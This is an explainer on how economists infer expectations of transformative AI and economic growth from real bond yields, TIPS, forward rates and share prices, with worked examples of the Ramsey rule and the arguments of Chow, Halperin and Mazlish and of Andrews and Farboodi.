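# Market-based forecasts of transformative technologies and economic growth

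## How prices can contain forecasts

A market-based forecast is an estimate of a future quantity, such as inflation or economic growth, that economists infer from the prices of bonds, shares and other assets. An asset's value today depends on what it will pay later and how much its owner will value that payment when it comes, so its price partly reflects what buyers and sellers expect. Economists have estimated expected inflation from US bond prices since the late 1990s, and more recently several have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). If investors thought that AI would soon make economic growth many times faster, that belief should affect the prices of even ordinary government bonds.

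### Bond prices and yields

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower pays fixed sums on fixed dates, while the price at which the bond changes hands moves from day to day. The simplest kind is the zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment at the end and none before. Its yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the borrower repays it. For a bond that pays $100 in *h* years,

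price = 100 / (1 + yield)^*h*

Suppose a bond that pays $100 in ten years costs $61.39 today. Its yield is 5%, because $61.39 growing at 5% a year becomes $100 in ten years. If more people want the bond and its price rises to $67.56, a new buyer earns only 4% a year. The yield falls whenever the price rises, because the final payment stays the same.

Most bonds also pay interest along the way, in instalments called coupons, and they behave the same way. In an example from the *Investor Bulletin* of the SEC, the US securities regulator, a ten-year bond with a 3% coupon costs $1,000. If market interest rates fall to 2% over the next year, the bond sells for $1,082; if they rise to 4%, it sells for $925. Long bonds change in price more than short ones. A fall in yields from 5% to 4% raises the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond by 10% and that of a thirty-year one by 33%.

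Daily changes in yields are small, so traders count them in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. On 3 December 2026 the yield on the ten-year US government bond fell by just under 2 basis points, to 5.056%, according to More's *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (2026). A one-basis-point change in yield changes the price of the $61.39 bond above by about six cents.

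### Nominal and real yields

Ordinary government bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, and their yields are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for inflation. If an investor earns 5% a year while consumer prices rise by 2% a year, the investor's purchasing power grows by about 3% a year, which is the real interest rate. Economic growth is growth in the quantity of goods and services, so a growth forecast has to start from a real rate.

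Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, give a fairly direct view of a real interest rate. They are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The government first auctioned them in January 1997, according to the US Treasury's *History of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, and now issues them for terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. The US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page explains that the principal is adjusted for inflation and the fixed coupon rate applies to the adjusted amount. If consumer prices rise by 3%, for example, a principal of $1,000 becomes $1,030. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted principal, or the original $1,000 if prices have fallen over the bond's life. Because the payments keep pace with inflation, the yield on TIPS is a real yield.

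The breakeven inflation rate is the nominal yield on an ordinary bond minus the real yield on an inflation-protected bond of the same length. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), an article on a German finance site, reports that the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) on 19 November 2026 at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at any ten-year TIPS auction since July 2002. The ordinary ten-year bond yielded 5.05% at the time, so breakeven inflation was 2.15%. Both bonds earn the same if inflation averages 2.15% a year over the decade, and TIPS earn more if it averages more than that.

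That 2.15% reflects more than investors' inflation forecast, though economists often call it that. *Measuring Market-Based Inflation Expectations* (Kliesen, 2021) describes the other components. Holders of ordinary bonds want some extra yield for the risk that inflation turns out higher than they expect, which widens the gap between the two yields. Holders of TIPS want some extra yield because TIPS are harder to sell quickly, which narrows the gap. Similarly, a real yield of 2.9% only approximates a real interest rate, and the corrections matter when it is used to forecast growth.

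### From beliefs to a price

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from a rule in financial theory that covers bonds and shares alike. An asset's price is the expected value of each future payment multiplied by a discount factor:

price = E[*M* × *Y*]

Here *Y* is the payment, E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures, and *M* is the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of consumption at a future date in a given state of the world. Economists usually call *M* the "stochastic discount factor" because its size depends on which future occurs. A safe real bond pays the same amount in every future, so its price depends on *M* alone.

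A hypothetical example shows how beliefs about AI affect such a price. Suppose a real bond pays $100 of today's purchasing power in ten years, and investors consider two possible futures, an ordinary one and an AI boom. In the ordinary future, a dollar then is worth 75 cents now. In the boom, everyone is far richer, so an extra dollar matters much less to them and is worth only 25 cents now. Investors who rule out the boom will pay $75 for the bond, which gives a yield of 2.9%. If they give the boom a 10% chance, the price is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 25 = $70 and the yield is 3.6%. At a 30% chance, the price is $60 and the yield is 5.2%.

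Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that this direction holds across most standard models of asset prices. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise until lending and borrowing match. They add that fear of extinction also raises rates. People have no reason to save for a date when nobody will be alive, so the discount factor in that future is zero. In the example, a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of a boom would put the bond at $67.50 and its yield at 4.0%. A high real yield alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect a boom or fear extinction.

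### Shares

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and the same rule prices it, except that *Y* is now uncertain too. If payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate for ever, the rule shrinks to a short formula:

share price = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate of payouts)

The discount rate is the annual return that shareholders require. With a payout of $5, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 2%, a share is worth $100. If news about AI raises expected payout growth to 3% and the discount rate stays at 7%, the price rises to $125. But faster growth across the whole economy also pushes up interest rates, and therefore the discount rate. With a discount rate of 8%, the share is worth $100 again. At 9%, it is worth only about $83, even though expected payout growth is higher than before.

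Chow and colleagues call the effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous for this reason, and also because fear of extinction would lower share prices while hopes of a boom might raise them. Andrews and Farboodi study mainly bonds for a similar reason. A share price may move because the discount factor changed or because expected profits changed, and the price alone does not show which. Share prices can, however, show which companies investors expect to profit, which government bond prices cannot.

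### Efficient markets and the joint-hypothesis problem

A price is useful as a forecast only if the people who set it have used the available information. According to the efficient market hypothesis, they have. Under the standard definition, from Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), a market is efficient when prices always "fully reflect" available information. In such a market, no trading rule based on that information can be expected to earn more than the normal return for holding the asset, because investors who notice that an asset is underpriced buy it until it no longer is.

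In a second review, *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of market efficiency "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. He thought a weaker version more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned. Efficiency does not require all investors to agree or be well informed. It may only require that enough of them have ready access to the facts.

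Fama considered another difficulty more serious than these costs. To check whether a price properly reflects information, an economist needs a model of how investors value assets, because only such a model can give the proper price. Any test of the market is therefore also a test of the model. When prices differ from the model's predictions, the data do not show whether the market or the model is wrong. Fama named this the joint-hypothesis problem. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, rate it at least as important as his definition of efficiency.

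An observer sees the two-future bond trading at $70 and wants to infer the probability that investors assign to an AI boom. If a dollar in the boom is worth 25 cents today, the probability is 10%; if it is worth 50 cents, the probability is 20%. The observer needs a model to estimate what a dollar in the boom is worth, because only the bond's price is observable.

In a different model, faster growth from AI can lower interest rates instead of raising them. In economist Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches people who own risky assets while those who hold safe bonds fall behind, so a safe dollar in that future is worth more to the bondholders. According to the abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If this model is right, low yields are not evidence against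 fast AI progress.

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted an early version of their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They concluded from the low 30- to 50-year real interest rates at the time that one of two things was probably true: either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The joint-hypothesis problem adds a third possibility, that the supposed link between AI and interest rates is wrong or too weak to detect. Much of the later dispute is about this third possibility.

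Even without AI, a fall in real yields can be misread as a forecast of weak growth. Between March 2020 and April 2021 the five-year TIPS yield fell by 1.87 percentage points, even though the US economy rebounded strongly in the second half of 2020 and professional forecasters expected strong growth in the two years after. Kliesen found the continued fall surprising and suggested that it might have little to do with growth. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised its share of all TIPS outstanding from about 8.75% to more than 21%, and other buyers may have wanted protection against inflation. Both would push TIPS prices up and real yields down.

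### What counts as transformative AI

Chow and colleagues, following the writer Holden Karnofsky, informally define "transformative AI" as AI that changes the human trajectory at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Comparing that with a bond yield requires a number. The usual choice is growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, which is how Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Davidson notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and so doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30% it would double every two to three. The 30% threshold is a round number, and Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had used a range of 20–30%.

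If a catastrophe halved world output, the recovery might also include a year of 30% growth. To exclude such rebounds, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) counts only years in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

Chow and colleagues use the 30% growth threshold to define aligned transformative AI, which acts in line with human values. They define unaligned transformative AI as AI that causes human extinction, so it has no growth figure.

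Andrews and Farboodi use "transformative AI" more broadly, to mean AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or the risk of extinction. They name no threshold, but a technology that raised growth from 2% to 4% for several decades would arguably qualify, even though it would fall far short of Davidson's 30%. So even if evidence shows that investors take transformative AI seriously in this sense, they may still give explosive growth almost no chance.

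### Levels and reactions

One way to find a forecast in a price is to look at its level. Chow and colleagues do this when they ask whether long-term real interest rates are as high as they would be if investors expected explosive growth or extinction. This approach tries to capture everything investors believe, but the level also reflects everything else that affects interest rates, including government borrowing and saving by ageing populations. A reader has to remove all of those effects before attributing any of the level to AI.

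Andrews and Farboodi use an event study, which examines how yields move around the release dates of new AI models. Other influences on yields, such as government debt and demography, change little in a few weeks, so this method excludes most of their effects. Fama thought event studies come closest to separating the question of market efficiency from the choice of a pricing model. However, they show only changes in belief. Investors who had long been certain of an AI boom would not react to one more sign of it, and a new AI model could lower investors' growth forecasts if it disappointed them, even if it was the best yet. A move in yields shows that investors learned something, but economists still need a pricing model to infer what they learned.

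The change in an interest rate over several years and its changes around AI news can point in opposite directions. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study the US natural rate, or r\*, the short-term real interest rate that investors and forecasters expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of r\* have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, as one might expect if AI were raising growth forecasts. But Christensen and Rudebusch's four estimates each fell by between 23 and 35 basis points in total over the three-day windows around AI news, such as model releases.

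The discussion below starts with the level of real interest rates, including the formula that links them to growth and how they are measured. It then examines whether real rates have followed expected growth in the past, and whether bond and share prices reflected the effects of the computer, the internet and older technologies in advance. AI share prices and company investment are covered next, as another measure of growth expectations. The remaining parts cover the design and findings of event studies, the rival explanations of why yields fell, and how much all this evidence should change a person's mind about transformative AI.

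## Turning a long-term interest rate into a growth forecast

The 30-year US government bond had a real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022. The yield had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year until it matured. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used these yields to argue that investors did not expect explosive growth or extinction within a few decades, because borrowers would then have had to offer much higher real yields. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years.

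### The growth formula

A household can consume one more unit today, or lend it at a real interest rate *r* and consume 1 + *r* units next year. Write *u′*(*C*) for marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit to someone who already consumes *C*. People also value a benefit slightly less simply because it comes later, and ρ (rho) is the annual rate at which they do so. The household has the balance right when moving a unit from one year to the other brings no gain:

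*u′*(*C*₀) = (1 + *r*) × *u′*(*C*₁) / (1 + ρ)

Economists call this condition the Euler equation. If the left side were larger, the household would do better to lend less and consume more now.

To bring in growth, economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by about θ (theta) percent whenever consumption rises by one percent, or *u′*(*C*) = *C*^−θ. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, the condition becomes

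1 + *r* = (1 + ρ) × (1 + *g*)^θ

and for small rates this is very nearly

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

This is the Ramsey rule. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if θ = 1, reduces it to a quarter if θ = 2, and reduces it only to 71% if θ = 0.5.

A household that expects to be richer can borrow against its future income, but the whole economy can't, because next year's output does not exist yet. When households in general expect to be richer, the interest rate has to rise until they are content to consume what is available today.

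In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues give an example in which ρ is 1% and θ is 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The table adds two other values of θ. Its last column uses *g* = (*r* − ρ)/θ to calculate the growth rate implied by the 2.9% real yield at which the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS in November 2026.

| θ | Real rate if growth is 1% | Real rate if growth is 30% | Growth implied by a 2.9% yield |
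|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 16% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 31% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3% | 61% | 1.0% |

The approximation gets rough at high growth rates. With interest compounded once a year, the 61% would be 71%.

Economists disagree about θ. The usual estimates that Chow and colleagues cite run from 0.5 to 5, so a yield of 2.9% could be consistent with anything from strong growth to almost none. But investors are not certain of a decade of explosive growth, because if they were, the ten-year yield would be 16% even if θ were only 0.5. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates in their data had never gone above 5%.

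More realistic models mostly add a constant to the rule. When people can't insure against losing their income, they save more, which lowers the interest rate at any given growth rate. In one such model that Chow and colleagues describe, the rule becomes *r* = ρ + θ*g* − γ, where γ depends on the income risk of whoever most wants to save. An extra percentage point of growth still adds θ points to the rate. If γ were one percentage point and θ were 1, the 2.9% yield would imply growth of 2.9% instead of 1.9%. Economists therefore need to know more to interpret the level of a yield than to interpret a change in it, as long as γ stays constant.

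### Whether extra consumption loses its value

The rule assumes that a dollar matters less to people as they get richer. That might not hold if AI gives them better things to buy. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, uses the example of television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If AI made goods better without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and interest rates might fall as advanced AI approached.

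Better quality makes an extra dollar more valuable only if θ is below 1, or if the improvement is something that no quantity of the old goods could have provided. Suppose the quality of everything doubles, and people enjoy one improved unit as much as two old ones. A dollar then buys the equivalent of twice as many old units, but people also already have twice as much. With θ = 2, the equivalent of one more old unit is worth only a quarter of what it was, so an extra dollar is worth half as much as before. With θ = 1, the two effects cancel.

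Entirely new goods fit that last description. According to Chow and colleagues, the economist Philip Trammell has shown that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even while consumption grows without limit. Andrews and Farboodi mention similar earlier work by Scanlon (2019). For example, a person might divide their income evenly among ten kinds of goods. If their income doubles and ten equally attractive new kinds appear, they buy the same amount of each old kind as before, and the last dollar they spend is worth as much to them as before. Faster growth would then not change interest rates.

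If new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by *a* percent a year, the formula becomes *r* = ρ + θ*g* − *a*. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and growth of 30%, *a* would have to be 29% to bring the real rate down to an ordinary-looking 2%. If *a* were 10%, the rate would still be 21%.

Antibiotics, cars and telephones all arrived while economists were collecting the data they use to estimate θ, so those estimates already include some of the effect of new goods. To have a further effect, AI would have to produce desirable new goods unusually quickly compared with the growth in spending, which it might. For example, people would have a strong reason to save if they expected to be able to buy a treatment in 2045 that added twenty healthy years to their lives. New goods could therefore plausibly weaken the link between growth and interest rates by quite a lot, but they would cancel it exactly only by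 coincidence or in a model built to produce that result.

People may also care about how much they consume compared with others. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. If AI then made everyone richer by the same amount, nobody would feel richer or save less.

That result depends on people caring about nothing else. Suppose instead that they care how far their consumption exceeds 90% of the average. When everyone's consumption doubles, that surplus doubles too. If marginal utility depends on the surplus in the same way it previously depended on consumption, the formula doesn't change. In the models that Chow and colleagues review, growth still raises interest rates when people compare their consumption with their own past consumption.

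### When the boom comes

A bond's yield reflects all the growth that investors expect before the bond matures. Suppose they are sure consumption will grow by 2% a year for twenty years and then by 30% a year for ten. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the short-term real rate should be 3% for the first twenty years and 31% for the next ten. The 30-year yield is roughly the average of these rates over the whole period, 12.3%, while the ten-year yield is just 3%. An observer could therefore date the boom by comparing the yields of bonds with different maturities.

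AI forecasters disagree about "takeoff speed", meaning how suddenly advanced AI would transform the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that their argument works for both fast and slow takeoffs. The yield would be high if people were much richer by the time the bond paid out, whether growth sped up before the most advanced systems existed or only afterwards.

Most households are not thinking about economic growth in the 2040s. Interest rates won't rise ahead of a boom that nobody foresees, but long yields can rise even if only bond traders foresee it. In the example, a trader who expects short-term rates of 31% from year 21 onwards will not lend for thirty years at 3%. Chow and colleagues cite a model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron (2022) that has this combination of short-sighted consumers and forward-looking markets. As long as households notice the boom once it is under way, their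 short-sightedness is a weak objection to using long yields. It matters more whether the traders are well informed.

Another reason short-term rates are a poor guide is that high real rates tend to go with low growth over a year or two. When a central bank raises rates, borrowing becomes more expensive and people spend less. Once prices and wages have had time to adjust, the central bank's influence on real rates fades and growth becomes the main influence. The argument therefore uses bonds of ten years or more.

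### Extinction and lesser disasters

If humanity has a chance δ (delta) of dying out in any given year, lenders demand extra interest for it, and the rule becomes

*r* = ρ + δ + θ*g*

A 1% annual risk of extinction adds only about one percentage point to real interest rates, even though it amounts to a 26% chance of extinction over thirty years.

There is almost no direct evidence that interest rates respond to the risk of extinction. Chow and colleagues looked for some but found studies of individual behavior instead. After a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few papers also found that people saved less during the Cold War if they thought nuclear conflict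 was more likely. These results support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not see. They are weaker evidence about bond yields, because one person's saving has no noticeable effect on the interest rate, and most people who expect to die young can still leave money to somebody.

Someone who fears doom might still save for the worlds in which they survive, but they have less reason to save as their chance of survival falls, unless people would badly need the money in those worlds. This is because money spent today is certain to benefit them, whereas saved money does so only if they survive.

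The risk of a catastrophe that falls short of extinction can lower long-term interest rates, because a dollar is worth more to people who have become poorer. In the earlier example of a ten-year bond, a 10% chance of extinction lowered the price from $75 to $67.50 and raised the yield from 2.9% to 4.0%. Suppose investors instead see a 10% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, and expect the government to keep paying its debts. With θ = 2, a dollar after the disaster is worth four times as much as it would be otherwise, so the bond costs $97.50 and yields 0.3%. If investors give extinction and the lesser disaster a 5% chance each, the yield is 1.9%, still well below the original 2.9%.

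Chow and colleagues agree that disasters of this kind probably lower real rates, because people save as a precaution. Their claim that fear of AI raises rates therefore applies only to fear of extinction. Many people worry about both, and the net effect on yields could easily be negative.

### Uncertain growth

So far investors have known how fast the economy would grow. When they don't, they worry more about slow growth than they look forward to fast growth, because an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are poor. This gives them a reason to hold safe bonds, which pushes yields down. If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with average *g* and variance *V*, Chow and colleagues show that

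*r* = ρ + θ*g* − ½θ²*V*

The last term is tiny in normal times. With θ = 2, if annual growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points, the term lowers the real rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with two percentage points if growth typically differs by ten.

Those figures assume that each year's growth is independent of other years', so good and bad years partly cancel out. AI creates a different kind of uncertainty, about the average growth rate over the next few decades. If that average could plausibly be two points higher or lower than investors expect, and θ = 2 as before, the uncertainty lowers the ten-year yield by 0.8 points and the 30-year yield by 2.4 points. Expected growth would have to be 1.2 points higher for all thirty years to offset the drop in the 30-year yield. AI could therefore make investors both more optimistic and less certain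 about growth without changing long-term yields.

### A modest probability of transformative AI

Many people think transformative AI will either arrive and change everything or fail to arrive, so a bell curve describes beliefs about it poorly. Andrews and Farboodi note that a future dollar could be worth nothing either because humanity is extinct or because everyone already has all they want. This suggests a simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published estimate.

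Suppose a bond is worth almost nothing to investors if transformative AI arrives before it matures, and they give this a probability *p*. The price falls to (1 − *p*) times what it would otherwise be. Spread over the *T* years of the bond's life, that raises the yield by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Probability of transformative AI before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year yield (percentage points) | Added to the 30-year yield (percentage points) |
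|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

These increases are small because investors average the bond's value in each future, not the interest rate. In the earlier example, certain growth of 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. If investors averaged rates, a 20% chance of such growth would add a fifth of the difference, or 5.6 points, but the table shows an increase of 0.7 points for the 30-year bond. Once the bond is worth nothing in the boom, even faster growth can't lower its price further, and the 80% chance of no boom still supports that price.

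The figures are also close to the most that a boom could add at a given probability. If growth of 30% begins ten years before a 30-year bond matures, and θ is 1, a dollar at maturity is worth about 9% of what it would be worth without the boom. A 20% chance of such a boom adds 0.67 percentage points to the bond's yield. If the boom begins only one year before maturity, the same chance adds 0.15 points.

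Investors who expect AI fairly soon may also demand almost the same extra yield on long bonds as on shorter ones. An investor who gives transformative AI a 20% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within thirty would demand an extra 2.2 percentage points on ten-year bonds and 2.3 on 30-year bonds. The gap would be large if investors were certain of a boom far in the future, but uncertainty about the boom can nearly eliminate it.

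Real yields at the end of 2022 were strong evidence against a high chance of transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence against a modest chance within thirty. Both the ten-year and the 30-year real yields were 1.6%. If investors had given transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years, the ten-year yield without AI would have been −5.3%, which is hard to believe, so Chow and colleagues' argument is well supported over that horizon. But a 20% chance within thirty years implies a 30-year yield without AI of 0.9%, which is ordinary. Even a 50% chance implies −0.7%, and the actual 30-year yield had been below zero in March 2022.

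The same calculation applies to the ten-year TIPS sold at a yield of 2.9% in November 2026. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would leave 0.7% for everything else, and a 50% chance would leave −4.0%. Investors could plausibly hold the first belief, but the second is very hard to reconcile with the yield.

To estimate the probability, an economist has to know what the yield would be without AI. An error of half a percentage point in that yield changes the estimated probability by up to 5 percentage points for a ten-year bond and 14 for a 30-year one. Errors of this size are normal, even in estimates of past changes. Christensen and Rudebusch used four models to estimate how far the natural rate had risen from its low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, and their estimates ranged from 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points.

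Investors' fear of stagnation can also hide their expectation of a boom, because the two push the long-term yield in opposite directions. Suppose investors see a 20% chance of a boom that makes the 30-year bond worthless, and some chance of thirty years without growth. In an ordinary future with 2% growth a year, people are 81% richer after thirty years. If they end up no richer and θ is 2, a dollar is worth about 3.3 times as much to them as in the ordinary future. A 9% chance of stagnation is then enough to cancel the effect of the 20% chance of a boom, and the yield is the same as if investors expected neither. If θ is 1, the chance of stagnation would have to be about 25%.

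Interest rates can fall even during a boom if the buyers of safe bonds miss out on it, as they do in the Maresca model that Marginal Revolution featured. But unequal gains can also raise rates. In an earlier model, from Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. The resulting race to build up wealth lifts one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it.

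## Measuring today's long-term real interest rate

Estimates of the long-term real interest rate can easily differ by half a percentage point, depending on which bonds economists use and how they adjust for inflation.

### Inflation-linked or ordinary bonds

A real rate can be read from TIPS yields or estimated by taking the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracting the inflation that forecasters expect over its life. TIPS are usually the better choice because they don't require a guess about what inflation bond buyers expect, but their history is short. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has monthly figures for ten-year TIPS from January 2003 and for 30-year TIPS only from February 2010, so researchers studying earlier decades have to subtract a forecast.

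The two methods agree only when the inflation forecast equals breakeven inflation, which was 2.15% at the TIPS auction of 19 November 2026. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports that David Enna, who runs the TIPS website Tipswatch, considered that figure highly unlikely as an inflation forecast and blamed the week's market turmoil. A forecaster who expected 3% inflation would subtract it from the ordinary bond's 5.05% yield and get a real rate of 2.05%, while TIPS yielded 2.90%. With θ = 1, the choice of method changes the implied growth rate by 0.85 percentage points.

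### Which maturity

The central bank influences even ten-year yields. An earlier article from the same German site, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), reports that the ten-year TIPS yield rose from 2.66% on 9 November to 2.91% on 13 November, while breakeven inflation hardly moved. The article attributes the rise to traders who expected the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to tighten policy, with about four rate increases priced in by September 2027. If the yield were read as a growth forecast with θ = 1, this rise would mean that investors had raised their forecast of annual growth over the whole decade by a quarter of a percentage point in less than a week.

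Temporary changes in the Fed's rate have less effect on the yields of longer bonds. If the Fed keeps its rate one point higher for three years, the ten-year yield rises by about 0.3 points and the 30-year yield by 0.1. An early AI boom would also have less effect on longer bonds' yields, so ten-year bonds suit a forecast for the mid-2030s and 30-year bonds suit one for the 2050s.

### Forward rates

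A 30-year yield covers both near and distant years, while a forward rate covers only the later ones. An investor can lock in a forward rate by buying a long bond and borrowing for a shorter period, and an economist can calculate it from the yields at two maturities.

On 23 November 2026 ten-year TIPS yielded 2.78% and 30-year TIPS 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen*. At those rates, $100 of today's purchasing power becomes $131.55 after ten years and $256.52 after thirty. The forward rate *f* for the last twenty years is the rate that turns the first sum into the second:

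131.55 × (1 + *f*)^20 = 256.52

This gives *f* = 3.4%. The true figure is roughly 0.1 percentage points higher, because the calculation treats TIPS, which pay coupons, as zero-coupon bonds.

Forward rates are better than yields at revealing a late boom. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a boom that started twenty years from now added 0.67 points to the 30-year yield. The forward rate for years 21 to 30 would rise by three times as much, or two points. But an error of 0.1 points in the 30-year yield also becomes an error of 0.3 points in that forward rate.

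The Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026) lists TIPS and ordinary yields for several maturities. The figures for 4 August 2026 imply these approximate forward rates:

| Years ahead | Real forward rate | Nominal forward rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2.14% | 4.33% | 2.19 |
| 6–10 | 2.66% | 4.93% | 2.27 |
| 11–20 | 3.10% | 5.73% | 2.63 |
| 21–30 | 3.38% | 5.18% | 1.80 |

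Distant forward rates evidently reflect much besides forecasts. If they were pure forecasts, the last column would be expected inflation, but it is hard to believe that investors expected inflation to average 2.6% from 2036 to 2046 and only 1.8% in the next decade. This also casts doubt on reading the real column as a forecast. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, it would mean that investors expected growth to speed up from 1.1% to 2.4% a year.

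### What else a yield contains

A real yield has four main parts:

real yield = average expected short-term real rate + term premium + liquidity premium + compensation for default

The term premium is the extra yield investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. It compensates them for the risk that the long bond's price will fall sharply before it matures. A 30-year US Treasury bond sold at a yield of 1.406% in August 2020 was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026 (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). The premium can be negative, because long bonds often gain value in recessions and some investors will accept a lower yield for that protection.

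TIPS carry a liquidity premium because they are hard to sell quickly. Richter puts the value of all TIPS at $2.16 trillion, or 6.8% of tradable US government debt, and the Fed owns 17.6% of them. The premium is usually modest but can become very large in a crisis. Monthly averages in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) show the ten-year TIPS yield rising from 1.68% in August 2008 to 2.89% in November, then falling to 1.75% by February 2009. After the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September, investors were desperate for cash and would buy TIPS only at a discount. With θ = 1, the growth formula would convert the rise from August to November into a 1.2-point increase in expected growth, even though the US was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

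Default risk is probably the smallest part. The US government can always create dollars to repay an ordinary bond. This works less well for TIPS, because creating dollars would push up prices, and TIPS payments rise with prices.

### Estimating r* from bond prices

Economists use term-structure models to estimate how much of a long-term yield reflects expected short-term rates. These models summarize each day's yields in a few numbers, such as their overall level and the gap between long and short yields. Economists estimate from past data how these numbers tend to change, and use the estimates to forecast short-term rates many years ahead. They also require that nobody could make a riskless profit by trading one maturity against another at the model's prices. The term premium is what remains of a long-term yield after subtracting the average forecast short-term rate and any liquidity premium.

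Christensen and Rudebusch measure r\*, the natural rate, as the average short-term real rate that investors expect over a five-year period starting five years from now. The real forward rate for those years is a rough approximation. On 23 November 2026, TIPS yielded 2.58% at five years and 2.78% at ten, so this forward rate was 2.98%. Subtracting a hypothetical term premium of 0.8 points and a hypothetical liquidity premium of 0.3 points would give an r\* of about 1.9%. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, this correction would lower implied growth from 2.0% to 0.9%.

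Christensen and Rudebusch use four models, which differ in their data and in which premiums they remove:

| Model | Data | Premiums removed |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | Ordinary yields from 1995, TIPS yields from 2003 | Term |
| D'Amico, Kim and Wei | Ordinary and TIPS yields, inflation, and surveys of forecasters, from 1983 | Term and liquidity |
| TIPS-only | Prices of individual TIPS | Term |
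| TIPS-only with liquidity adjustment | Prices of individual TIPS | Term and liquidity |

At any given time, the highest and lowest of the four estimates are about one percentage point apart, which with θ = 1 changes implied growth by the same amount. The two models that include ordinary bonds also need assumptions about inflation, which the pandemic and the price surge after it may have made inaccurate. The TIPS-only models avoid that problem but use less information. All four show r\* falling and then rising at similar times, so the changes in the estimates are more trustworthy than their levels.

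These models have another weakness for readers interested in AI. Because r\* is an average of possible future interest rates, even a small chance of a boom should raise it a lot. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of 30% growth would add 5.6 percentage points to the average expected rate but only 0.7 points to the 30-year yield. This gap would be a large negative term premium. Economists estimate these models on data that start in 1983 or later, a period without any such boom, so the models would probably miss both the jump in r\* and the negative premium.

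### Yields in January 2023 and November 2026

Real yields are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues first published their argument. The table compares yields on 23 November 2026 with the averages for January 2023, which come from FRED for ten-year TIPS and from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) for 30-year TIPS. The 20-year entries are estimates that assume the 20-year yield had the same relative position between the other two as on 4 August 2026. The growth rates use ρ = 1% and are not corrected for premiums.

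| TIPS | January 2023 | November 2026 | Implied growth, θ = 1 | Implied growth, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year yield | 1.29% | 2.78% | 0.3%, then 1.8% | 0.1%, then 0.9% |
| 20-year yield (estimate) | 1.4% | 3.0% | 0.4%, then 2.0% | 0.2%, then 1.0% |
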